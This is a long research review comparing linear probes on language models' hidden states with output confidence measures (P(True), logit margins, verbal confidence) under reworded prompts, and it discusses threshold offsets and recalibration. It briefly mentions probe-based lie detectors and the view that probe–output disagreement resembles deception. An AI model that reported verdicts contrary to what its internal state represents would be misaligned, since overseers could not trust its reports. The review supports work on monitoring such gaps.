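A confidence measure that changes little when the prompt is reworded is not always a good one. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compared three confidence measures for a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,500 facts, each with two paraphrased prompts. Verbal confidence and P(True) changed by about 0.025 between paraphrases, while the share of sampled answers that agreed with one another changed by 0.163.

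Matta and colleagues conclude that the first two readouts look far more stable here only because both gave nearly every answer a score close to 1, which left little room for the scores to vary. On a separate set of 1,500 factual questions, the AUROCs of these two readouts were 0.56 and 0.60, little better than guessing, while agreement among samples reached 0.83. Their measure may exaggerate the ceiling effect, because it uses the highest confidence among 16 answers to each prompt, which is more likely to be near 1 than a typical score is.

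Ghosh and colleagues found a related problem at the other end of the scale. They converted the models' verbal labels to probabilities and calibrated them on held-out questions. On 842 test questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly, these verbal scores had a lower calibration error than agreement among sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070), but they were well calibrated largely because they stayed near 28%. Their resolution, a measure of how far the accuracy of each group of similarly scored answers departs from the overall accuracy, was only half that of agreement.

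When confidence scores are close together, the usual tests can make them look more or less stable than they are. The scores shift little because they have little room to move, and their rank correlation is low because tiny differences decide the order. The correlation of 0.126 and the shift of 0.025 both partly reflect a tendency to state near-certainty.

### Verbal confidence in stronger models

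More capable models give more consistent confidence scores across prompts. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) put the same 100 factual questions to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two ways, first asking each model to rate its confidence between 0 and 1, then asking it to accompany its answer with a score in that range. The two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, or 0.84 and 0.86 with web search switched on.

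These correlations are much higher than those of Ghosh and colleagues, but the test was much easier, since the phrasings shared a scale and differed by a few words. A Pearson correlation is also unaffected by any shift that is the same for every item, so the result doesn't show whether the overall level of confidence stayed the same across phrasings.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a harder test. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average outcome. They used 16 separate prompts for each case, asking once for a numerical probability, twice for a choice from a graded scale, and thirteen times for a yes-or-no decision. Twelve of the decisions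 came in sets of three that call for the same answer from someone who maximizes expected value. For example, one prompt might tell the model to recommend screening if the probability of kidney disease is at least one third, another might say that missing a case is twice as bad as a needless screening, and a third might offer a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 otherwise.

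Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single number per case could account for all 16 outputs. They call this number z and interpret it as the model's degree of belief. In their statistical model, the stated probability varies randomly around z, and the chance of a "yes" in decision j is given by

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

Because β is positive, a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. Some such restriction is needed because one real number can encode any pattern of behaviour if the rules for decoding it are flexible enough. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely when the right-hand side is zero. With α = 2.2 and β = 2, for example, this happens at z = 0.25, and the chance of "yes" is 90% at z = 0.5 and 10% at z = 0.1. A larger β makes the switch from "no" to "yes" sharper.

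The researchers estimated α, β and the other parameters on one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred z from some of the outputs and used it to predict the rest. In one version they used the three probability judgments to predict the thirteen decisions, and in another they did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, an extension of AUROC to outputs with more than two values. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for weaker ones. Giving each case two latent numbers instead of one, or allowing more flexible curves, did not improve the predictions.

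They also measured how much predictive performance one stated probability recovers on its own. Suppose z predicts an output with a concordance of 0.90 when inferred from all the other outputs, and 0.87 when inferred from the stated probability alone. Guessing gives 0.5, so the stated probability recovers 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93%, of the improvement above guessing. In the best models, the actual share was over 90%. Asking these models once for a number is therefore nearly as informative as asking fifteen questions, though it is a considerably poorer substitute in weak models.

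This result also covers whether the level of confidence stays stable, which Kale's correlations could not address. Smolin and Wilder used the fitted α and β to compute the value of z at which each decision changed, then compared it with the threshold in the instructions. The two values were close in all three framings for GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined in this way. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models can still have a shared degree of belief behind their outputs but convert it into numbers and choices inconsistently. This could also explain the low correlations in the small Qwen models, though near-constant scores provide little evidence of a shared belief.

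The two studies differ in more than the strength of the models. Smolin and Wilder prompted the model to reason before answering, and their cases involved real uncertainty (only 18% of the patients had kidney disease), so the stated probabilities could vary. The relevant information was also in the prompt, whereas Ghosh and colleagues' recall questions depended on what the model had learned in training. All 16 prompts described each case in the same words, so the experiment shows that strong models respond consistently to different requests about a case, but it did not test whether paraphrasing the case would change z.

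Other evidence suggests that consistency is improving. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares two generations of GPT, Claude and Gemini models as judges of whether texts are faithful to their sources. The verdicts of newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched their stated confidence more closely than those of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did. This result doesn't measure how much answers change when the prompt is rephrased, but if a model's verdicts conflict with its stated confidence, either one is unlikely to be stable.

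### Wording or chance?

A model's stated confidence can vary between repeated runs of one prompt as well as between phrasings. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which examines models' choices about risk, separates these using a distinction from psychological testing. Sampling stability is agreement between repeated runs of one prompt, and perturbation stability is agreement between prompts that differ only in irrelevant details. Comparing one response to each of two prompts can't separate the two sources of variation. If a model states 70% under one phrasing and 80% under another, but repeated runs of the first phrasing range from 60% to 85%, the difference is little evidence that the phrasing mattered.

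When models reason before answering, their stated confidence can vary a lot between runs. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The models' decisions also tended to fit probabilities stated after the same piece of reasoning better than those stated after a different one. So two runs may give different numbers because the model reasoned its way to a different degree of belief each time, in which case an accurate readout would have to change too.

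## Does a new prompt change the model's verdict or only its report?

When a new prompt changes a model's answer about a claim, it may have changed the information in the hidden state about whether the claim is true, or only how the model converts that information into an answer. A probe can give a steadier reading than the model's answers only in the second case.

### Two directions in the same space

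A linear probe computes its score as w·h + b, and the model computes its logit margin in much the same way. The logits of "YES" and "NO" are each the dot product of the final hidden state and a fixed list of weights for that token. The margin is therefore u·h, where u is the "YES" weights minus the "NO" weights. Unlike w, u comes from the model's own training.

If a new prompt moves the hidden state from h to h + δ, the scores change by

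probe: w·(h + δ) − w·h = w·δ

margin: u·(h + δ) − u·h = u·δ

Once both scores are on a common scale, the readout whose direction is closer to perpendicular to δ is steadier, and that could be either the probe or the output.

Suppose the hidden states of true statements lie at (1, 0) and those of false ones at (−1, 0), with w = (1, 0) and u = (1, 1). A new prompt then adds δ = (0, 3) to every hidden state.

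| | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of a true statement | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Hidden state of a false statement | (−1, 0) | (−1, 3) |
| Probe score, true and false | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| Logit margin, true and false | 1 and −1 | 4 and 2 |
| Answer, true and false | YES and NO | YES and YES |

The probe's scores stay the same, but every margin is now positive, so the model answers YES to everything. P(True) for a false statement rises from 0.27 to 0.88. The true statements still have the higher margins, so AUROC stays at 1. Subtracting 3 from every margin would restore the original answers. A δ of (3, −3) would instead leave the margins unchanged and raise the probe's scores to 4 and 2.

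The threshold offset is the average margin divided by the standard deviation of the margins. In the example it goes from 0 to 3. Psychologists draw a similar distinction, between sensitivity and criterion, in signal detection theory, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies that theory to language models. Sensitivity is the distance between the evidence for the two classes, divided by its spread. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two classes. The new prompt in the example changes only the criterion.

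A single correction works in this example because δ is the same for every statement. If the prompt moved only the false statements, their margins would be 2 while those of the true statements stayed at 1, and no single correction could restore the order. Real probes also often use a middle layer, where the shift may differ from that in the final layer.

Training on several prompts can teach a probe to ignore the shifts between them. Suppose that under the first prompt true statements lie at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1). Both entries predict truth equally well, so logistic regression gives them equal weight, and a δ of (0, 3) would change the probe's scores. If the training data also includes the same statements under the second prompt, at (1, 4) and (−1, 2), the second entry predicts truth less well, because it is higher for false statements under the second prompt than for true ones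 under the first. The probe then learns to rely on the first entry. The results of *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) fit this account: adding chat formatting to a probe's training examples improved it, and adding questions of a type the paper calls "forced-opposite" produced the most robust probe.

Probes trained on one prompt often lack this protection. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on statements without an instruction did not transfer consistently to prompts that asked whether the statement was correct. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), replacing the standard prompt with the question alone lowered one kind of probe's AUROC by 8.1 points on one task. Shifting every item's activations by the same amount cannot lower a linear probe's AUROC, so the new prompt must have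 shifted some items' activations differently from others.

### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a real model in nearly the same state as the one in the example. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises, and told it to answer YES or NO. Of the 1,200 conclusions, 600 were valid, and the 600 invalid ones each differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as a negation or two swapped phrases. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

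The arguments followed 30 logical structures, each applied to 20 topics. Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for all 30. The probe's AUROC was 0.964, although part of that score came from how plausible a conclusion sounds without its premises. The logit margin, which needs no training, had an AUROC of 0.887, so the model's output already contained most of the information that the probe found. But every margin was positive, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

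The researchers improved the model's accuracy by changing one number, the margin above which an answer counted as YES. They used 29 structures to choose a new threshold of about 2.9 instead of 0, which raised accuracy on the held-out structures from 50% to 81%. This closed nearly four fifths of the gap between the model's answers and the probe, which was 89.8% accurate. Using the median margin as the threshold worked just as well and required no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid.

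Most of the remaining gap arose because u separated valid from invalid conclusions less well than the probe's direction did. Relative to their spread, the two groups were only 75% as far apart along u as along the probe's direction. In the 4-billion-parameter version of the model, the separation was the same along both directions.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when choosing between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
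| Accuracy after the correction | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The threshold was already about right for this prompt in the two larger models, so the correction made almost no difference. When the 8B model could write freely, its accuracy fell to 84.8%, largely because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Taking the answer from the margin avoids that problem without a probe.

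The probe's lead can also be small outside logic exercises. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on medical questions. Their probe beat two output-based measures by 6 to 11 points of AUROC but only matched a third, P(True), which they took from the same prompt.

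### How the offset varies across prompts

Villuri and colleagues also measured the margins in 120 combinations of five models, three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. In the 90 combinations where the labels were meaningful words, accuracy tended to be lower when the size of the threshold offset was larger (rank correlation −0.93), and it was near 50% once the offset exceeded about two standard deviations.

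Some negative correlation is inevitable, because on a balanced test a threshold far from the middle of the margins always lowers accuracy. The small change in separation is more informative. For Phi-3.5-mini, the margin's AUROC stayed between 0.954 and 0.968 across 18 configurations. For Qwen3-4B, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts fell from 0.107 to 0.022 once each prompt had its own threshold. The account fits weaker models less well. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the margin's AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.82, so the prompt affected more than the threshold.

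In the other 30 configurations, the labels were arbitrary symbols, such as B for a conclusion that follows and A for one that does not. Changing the labels moves h and also replaces u, which depends on the two answer tokens. With one order of the options, the margin's AUROC for Qwen3-4B was 0.03, so an invalid conclusion had a higher margin than a valid one in 97% of pairs. The model still distinguished valid from invalid conclusions but matched them to the wrong symbols, so accuracy stayed near 50% even when the threshold was moved.

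Villuri and colleagues found that a new prompt often shifts the margins while largely preserving their separation. They did not run the probe across all these configurations, so their test cannot show that the probe's scores would have stayed the same under those prompts.

### Failures that a new threshold cannot repair

The correction recovered less in Yan, Wang and Pan's *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026). Its logic problems had three possible answers, "true", "false" and "unknown", and Qwen3.5-9B favoured "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 problems with new vocabulary. Yan and colleagues added one constant to every "true" score and another to every "false" score, chosen so that the three answers came up about equally often on a separate set of unlabelled problems. For one problem whose correct answer was "true", the scores for "true", "false" and "unknown" were −5.89, −6.18 and −3.49. Adding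 constants of 3.25 and 1.55 raised the first two to −2.64 and −4.63, which made "true" the highest-scoring answer.

This correction raised the 9B model's accuracy from 33.3% to 60.2%, closing about half the gap to a probe's 83.0%. It raised the 2B model's accuracy only to 38.1%, closing about a seventh of the gap to the probe's 66.1%. Part of the initial failure came from the scoring method, which added up the log probabilities of the whole answer and a closing tag. Scoring only the first answer token gave the 9B model 56.8% accuracy without any correction.

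*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) argues that moving a threshold cannot explain why some models rank false statements above true ones, which is a more basic objection to the threshold account. Apertus 1.5 8B did this with negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The AUROC of its answers, converted from Laubrock's measure of sensitivity, was about 0.27, while a probe trained on negated statements reached 1. After post-training, the model's answers also separated true negated statements from false ones perfectly.

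Laubrock found reversed rankings in post-trained models too, when they judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. For newspaper texts, the AUROC of Qwen3-8B's answers was about 0.24, although probes separated the two kinds of text well. Here it is less clear that the model has the right verdict and misreports it. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, and a probe trained on newspaper texts ranked chat messages in the wrong order. The model may treat the wrong features as signs of AI writing, while the probe learns the right ones from its labels.

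Even so, changing the prompt in Laubrock's experiments mostly affected the threshold. Reversing the order of the two answer options moved the threshold by 0.78 on average and sensitivity by 0.16, both in units of spread. The change in sensitivity was small but not negligible, especially as many models were close to guessing.

### How a model produces a stated percentage

Verbal confidence is harder to analyse this way because the model writes it as text instead of choosing between two fixed answers. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B produces it. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer and a request for its confidence in that answer. They swapped hidden states between prompts at the line break right after the answer. Inserting the state from a low-confidence answer into the prompt for a high-confidence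 one lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swapping states at the next token had no such effect.

The line break comes before the request, so the hidden state at the line break cannot depend on how the request is worded. To test whether the model uses this state later, Kumaran and colleagues blocked the last token of a short prompt from drawing on it directly. This changed the first token of the reply in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% when they blocked a control token. Blocking direct access to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. The model therefore seems to assess its answer before anyone asks for a confidence level, and to retrieve that assessment when it replies.

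If the model stores an assessment of its answer and later draws on it to report confidence, a reworded request can change the report without changing the assessment. But the evidence for a single store is incomplete. When the researchers disrupted the answer tokens and then restored only the state at the line break, stated confidence recovered only partially. With a longer prompt, the blocking had no effect, perhaps because the information passed through other tokens. The stored state also contains more than token probabilities. It explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10%.

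The reporting stage can add its own bias. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two models with 3 billion parameters that answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers selected cases in which the model was confident in a wrong answer but became much less confident when they replaced it with the right one. By comparing the two versions, they found a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that push the rating upwards. Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections in each model eliminated 74–79% of its preference for high ratings over low ones in these cases.

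Many of the same components appeared across different sets of questions, and they responded to the answer largely regardless of whether it was correct. Much of the inflation therefore resembles a threshold offset. Subtracting a fixed vector from the output of each of ten components reduced Qwen2.5-3B's expected calibration error from 0.492 to 0.111 on one dataset. For Llama-3.2-3B, a strong version of this intervention reduced the calibration error to 0.020. A weaker version reduced it only to 0.063 but gave a smaller average squared error (0.146 against 0.161). The stronger version probably removed useful differences between answers along with the overconfidence.

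A change of prompt can also alter how stated confidence relates to accuracy. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted one probe to predict how often Qwen2.5-7B answers a question correctly and another to predict its stated confidence. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). A prompt could therefore move one score while leaving the other nearly unchanged, as in the example with w and u. The scores may still be related, because hidden states can vary along both directions at once.

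Miao and Ungar took the difference between the model's average hidden states at high and low confidence and compared it with the difference at high and low accuracy. When the prompt asked only for confidence, the cosine between the two differences was as high as 0.26. When it asked for an answer and a confidence level together, the cosine was as low as −0.63. If stated confidence rises as accuracy falls, subtracting a constant will not correct it. The two prompts set different tasks, though, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of rephrasing a request.

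### How much would recalibration remove?

Before these experiments, *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) had already suggested that probes and outputs differ mainly in calibration. It compared probes with the answer probabilities of two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three datasets. Most disagreements between the two readouts occurred where at least one was uncertain, although some researchers had likened such disagreements to deception. CREAK, a set of factual assertions, was the only dataset with many cases in which the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong. The probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, while GPT-J's answer probabilities were poorly calibrated on two.

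GPT-J's probe was more accurate than its outputs on all three datasets: 62.5% against 61.8% on yes-no questions, 88.6% against 84.1% on science questions and 71.0% against 50.4% on CREAK. A model that nearly always gave the same answer would score about as low as the outputs did on CREAK, so a threshold offset could explain that result. Liu and colleagues did not test a correction for this, and they used one prompt template per experiment. The probes were also trained on labelled examples, while the models received none. After GPT2-XL was fine-tuned on correct question-answer pairs, its outputs were more accurate than its probe on two of the three datasets.

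For reasonably capable models answering with meaningful words, recalibration would remove most of the instability in the level of the margins. Using a separate threshold for each prompt reduced the spread in Qwen3-4B's accuracy by about four fifths. In another experiment, Villuri and colleagues added four worked examples to the 0.6B model's prompt. The offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%, almost the same as with the one-number correction. The rank correlation between the old and new margins was 0.79. If the margins are roughly normally distributed and equally spread under both prompts, a typical margin would still differ by about 0.6 standard deviations after correcting for the offset, compared with more than 4.6 before.

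This benefit depends on recalibrating for each prompt. When Villuri and colleagues applied a threshold from one phrasing to another, accuracy was 77–83% if the two phrasings had similar offsets, but 63–75% if the offsets differed by two standard deviations. Recalibration without labels also needs a batch of claims and a good estimate of how many are true, so it cannot correct the score of a single claim under an unfamiliar prompt.

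Centring the margins separately for each prompt can also remove changes that ought to remain. In one experiment, Laubrock told models that 20% or 80% of the texts they would judge came from an AI. Going from 20% to 80% should raise the log odds that a text is AI-written by ln 16, or about 2.8. Before post-training, all six models moved by less than this, and afterwards five of them moved by 3.7 to 10.9. Centring would erase the justified part of the shift along with any excess.

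## Which changes less when the same claims are reworded?

Mahaut and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of probes and output confidence on the same reworded claims, and three later studies have also tested both on altered inputs. Neither was consistently more stable; the result depended on which kind of stability the researchers measured and whether they kept the probe fixed.

Researchers train a frozen probe on the original inputs and apply it unchanged to the altered ones. To retrain a probe, they fit a new classifier to each altered set and test it on held-out items from that set. Freezing shows whether a particular readout is stable, while retraining shows whether the hidden states still separate true statements from false ones at all. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) investigated the second question in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. Xia and colleagues froze their probes,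 as did Mahaut's team and Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*.

| Study | What changed | Probe | Kind of stability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahaut and colleagues | Wording of the claim | Frozen | Separation | All readouts about equally steady |
| Mahaut and colleagues | Wording of the claim | Frozen | Level | Wide spread for some facts, with no figures for output confidence |
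| Haller and colleagues | Typos, punctuation, word order, negation, language | Retrained | Separation | P(True) declined faster in an 8B model, probes in a 70B model |
| Huang and colleagues | Format, language or phrasing of a task | Frozen | Separation | Ordinary probe lost its lead over output confidence |
| Xia and colleagues | Instruction that asks for the answer | Frozen | Level | One probe moved about twice as far as P(True) |

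### Paraphrases and translations

The 2024 comparison covered eight open models from the Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 47 billion parameters. The true statements came from a set of facts drawn from Wikipedia, such as Victor Hugo's birth in France. Mahaut and colleagues made a false version of each by swapping in a different item of the same kind ("Victor Hugo was born in China"). They trained a small neural network on the hidden states of about 54,000 statements and kept 13,600 others for testing. They compared it with the probability of "Yes" when the prompt asks whether the statement is true, a stated confidence from 1 to 10, and the average log probability of the statement's tokens.

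They measured separation by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, and recall is the share of true claims that the readout accepts. Lowering the cutoff raises recall and usually lowers precision, and AUPRC averages precision over the whole range of recall. A perfect readout gets 1, as with AUROC, but the score for guessing varies with the data, because it equals the share of true claims, which was 0.5 for these statements.

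On the original wordings, the probe was best at separating true claims from false ones. Its AUPRC was between 0.87 and 0.96 in seven of the eight models, on average about 0.3 higher than the token log probability's. The other readouts scored at least 0.1 lower than the probe, except for the verbal confidence of one instruction-trained Mistral model, which came close.

The researchers had a Mixtral model write ten paraphrases of each statement. A second model checked that each paraphrase implied the original and followed from it, and about eight per statement passed. The researchers then built ten test sets, each with one randomly chosen paraphrase of every statement, and applied the same probes and prompts as before. AUPRC varied by only 5 to 10 percentage points across the test sets for every readout, so the probe had no clear advantage in stability, although it remained the most accurate.

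This test can miss large changes in individual scores. Suppose a probe scores seven of the eight paraphrases of every true statement near 1 and the eighth near 0. About one in eight true statements in each test set would then get a low score, so AUPRC would barely change from set to set.

A second kind of probe, which predicts from a question alone whether the model will answer it correctly, changed the most under paraphrase. The standard deviation of its AUPRC across the ten sets of reworded questions was highest for Mistral 7B, at 3 percentage points. But most of the other readouts performed close to chance on this task even with the original questions, so their scores had little room to fall. The models also answered only 11% to 27% of the questions correctly, which makes AUPRC more sensitive to the scores of a few items.

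Translation was a harder test because the probes were trained only on English statements. Their AUPRC was between 0.73 and 0.91 in French and between 0.61 and 0.91 in Polish, and probes on the larger models and the instruction-trained Mistral model lost the least performance. Output confidence was less reliable. The probability of "Yes" was no better than guessing in the Mistral models, and neither was verbal confidence in some cases. A probe trained on English statements can therefore still work in another language, at least for simple facts and in models that handle the language well.

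### What retraining the probe reveals

A frozen probe can do worse on altered statements either because the hidden states of true and false statements now differ along another direction or because they no longer differ. Suppose the hidden states of true and false statements lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and adding typos moves them to (0, 1) and (0, −1). A frozen probe with w = (1, 0) now gives every statement a score of 0, so its AUROC falls to 0.5. A probe retrained on the altered statements would have w = (0, 1) and separate them perfectly. But if the typos had moved both groups to (0, 0), no new probe could tell them apart.

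Haller and colleagues wanted to detect the second kind of failure, a loss of the distinction in the hidden states themselves. They tested ten models from four families on altered versions of the statements in four datasets. Some alterations added noise, such as up to five typos or a stray punctuation mark every few characters. Others reordered the words to match the speech of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, negated the statement, or translated it into French or Spanish. For each altered set, the researchers trained new linear and nonlinear probes, more than 2,000 in all. They also computed P(True) by giving the model six worked examples and having it choose between "(A) correct" and "(B) incorrect".

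They expected separation to fall as statements became less like the model's training data. Since most of that data is not public, they estimated the similarity by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of a sentence's token probabilities. Less familiar text has a higher perplexity. For each readout, they fitted a straight line to AUROC against the average perplexity of the altered sets. A steeper downward slope means the readout loses separation faster as perplexity rises.

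On True-False, a dataset of short factual statements, all three readouts of Llama 3.1 8B began with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The slope was −0.64 for P(True) and −0.43 and −0.46 for the two probes. (The paper's text gives the first of these values to the linear probe, and its tables give it to the nonlinear one.) In the 70-billion-parameter model the order was reversed. The following slopes are those in the tables:

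| | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear probe | −0.45 | −0.43 | −1.53 |
| Linear probe | −0.49 | −0.46 | −0.98 |
| P(True) | −0.71 | −0.64 | −0.37 |

The probes' advantage in the 8B model is uncertain, because the slopes have standard errors of 0.07 to 0.09. The comparison also favours the probes, which are retrained on each altered set, while P(True) relies on the model's fixed output weights. Correcting the threshold offset would not help P(True), since AUROC does not depend on it. Despite this disadvantage, the 70B model's P(True) declined less steeply than either retrained probe on all four datasets, although the difference on TruthfulQA was within the margin of error.

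The choice of layers may explain part of the reversal. For each model, Haller's team used the best of six layers: 16, 20, 24, 28, the eighth from the end and the last. These span the second half of the 8B model, which has 32 layers. The 70B model has 80, so none of the six falls between about a third and nine tenths of the way through. Xi and colleagues found the best layers of their two reasoning models in that range. The layers Haller's team tested worked very well on the original statements, with an AUROC of about 0.98, but a middle layer might have held up better on the altered ones.

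In other model families, neither probes nor outputs are consistently more stable. In OLMo 2 13B the slopes on True-False were −0.62 for the nonlinear probe and −0.70 for P(True), and in Gemma 3 12B they were −0.17 and −0.19. Comparing slopes across models is risky because each model computes its own perplexities. The slopes are also not fully standardized. A fully standardized slope would equal a correlation and could not fall below −1, but the steepest in the study is −5.30. A flat slope may mean only that the readout's AUROC started near 0.5. For this reason, the researchers left a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, whose AUROC began at 0.59, out of their comparison of sizes.

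The slope also depends on which questions are used. For MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, the paper reports two slopes for the 8B model's nonlinear probe, −1.76 and −0.53. The first comes from 11 subjects, including three in high-school history, where the questions are long and the slopes for the individual subjects are about −2. The second appears to come from the full benchmark. The corresponding slopes for P(True) are −1.95 and −0.59, so the two readouts declined at about the same rate on both sets of questions. On only the questions that the model answered correctly, both slopes were −0.67, so neither readout was more robust when the model knew the answer.

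Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to their training data. Their evidence is strongest for noise, where AUROC fell roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. But noise can also remove or change information in the claim. One substituted letter turns "Tehran is in Iran" into "Tehran is in Iraq", and a readout should respond to that. Translation lowered the probe's AUROC considerably but hardly raised perplexity, so unfamiliar text doesn't fully explain the drop. The researchers did not include ordinary English paraphrases because they found it hard to generate ones that were both faithful and unusual.

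Negating the statements had no effect on the AUROC of the retrained probes but noticeably lowered that of P(True). However, a retrained probe learns from the negated statements and their labels, so it can use a different direction from before, even the opposite one. Its success shows that the hidden states still separate the two classes, but not that a probe trained on the original statements would give the right scores. Retraining also can't measure whether the order or level of the scores is stable, since the scores before and after the change come from different classifiers.

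### Frozen probes on altered tasks

Huang and colleagues asked which readout best predicts whether a model's answer is correct when the same task is presented differently. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B Instruct on five tasks. In one, the model had to say whether an item's price fell between two bounds. In another, it read a sentence that named one person twice and another person once, and had to return the name that appeared once. Each task was altered in two ways. Across the tasks, the alterations included adding typos, changing the currency sign, replacing English names with Chinese ones, and rephrasing the whole prompt.

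The researchers tested output confidence, an ordinary probe at the last token of the prompt, and features that affect the model's answer. A probe can pick up anything in the hidden state that correlates with correct answers, including information the model doesn't use. To find what the model uses, the researchers copied part of the hidden state from one prompt into another and checked whether the output changed as predicted. For example, one part might record whether the name to return came first or second in the sentence. Copying "first" into a prompt whose correct answer is the second name should then make the model return the first name.

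They trained all the probes on the original inputs and froze them. Averaging their AUROCs over the five tasks, and over the two altered versions of each, gives these results:

| | Original inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence (average log probability of the first tokens) | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Probe on causally located features | 0.90 | 0.78 |

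The ordinary probe began with a clear lead over output confidence but lost all of it. Its worst result was on the rephrased version of the names task, where its AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing. Output confidence also fell sharply there, from 0.94 to 0.65. The probe did better on some other alterations. When a task about identifying books used a longer passage, for instance, the probe's AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.63 for this measure of output confidence. But another measure of output confidence, which used only the probabilities of the answer tokens, reached 0.93.

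Counterfactual simulation was the best method overall, with the highest AUROC on eight of the ten altered inputs. It takes the causally located part of the hidden state for a new input and inserts it into several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the outputs change as they should, the model probably computed that part correctly, so the method predicts that the model's answer to the new input is correct. With Chinese names, the method's AUROC was 0.997, almost the same as on the original inputs.

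These results suggest that a probe is more robust when it uses information that the model's answer depends on. But finding that information requires a good account of how the model performs the task. Such accounts exist for the price and names tasks, but only partial ones exist for recalling facts. On MMLU, where the questions share little except their multiple-choice format, the causal methods did not consistently beat output confidence. Huang's team found that output confidence does comparatively well when a task relies on memory and has a fixed set of answers. Judging a factual statement "True" or "False" is such a task, so P(True) may be more robust than the averages in the table suggest.

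The alterations were also harsher than ordinary rewording, because the researchers deliberately chose ones that lowered the model's accuracy. Rephrasing the names task reduced accuracy from 98% to 71%. If the model changes its answer, the claim being scored also changes, so the study compares how well each readout separates correct from incorrect answers before and after the alteration. It doesn't track the score of any one claim.

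### How far individual scores move

Mahaut and colleagues also measured how stable the level of the probe's scores was, by taking their standard deviation across the paraphrases of each fact. It was close to 0 for many facts, but reached about 0.5 for others and was higher in a few cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 means that roughly half of the paraphrases score near 0 (almost certainly false) and the rest near 1 (almost certainly true).

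They take this as a sign that the models encode some facts inconsistently. But the probe was trained on statements that followed a limited number of templates, so it may have learned features of those templates that a paraphrase removes. Retraining it on paraphrases would help distinguish these explanations, but the study used only frozen probes. A few paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly. For example, one statement described Michie Mee as an actress by profession, and a paraphrase called her an artist who acts for a living.

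They reported this spread only for the probe, which they had chosen as the most accurate readout. The probe's 0.5 isn't directly comparable with the shift of 0.025 that Matta and colleagues measured for P(True) between two paraphrases, because 0.5 comes from the upper end of a distribution across facts, while 0.025 is an average. The P(True) scores also had little room to change, whereas the probe's scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

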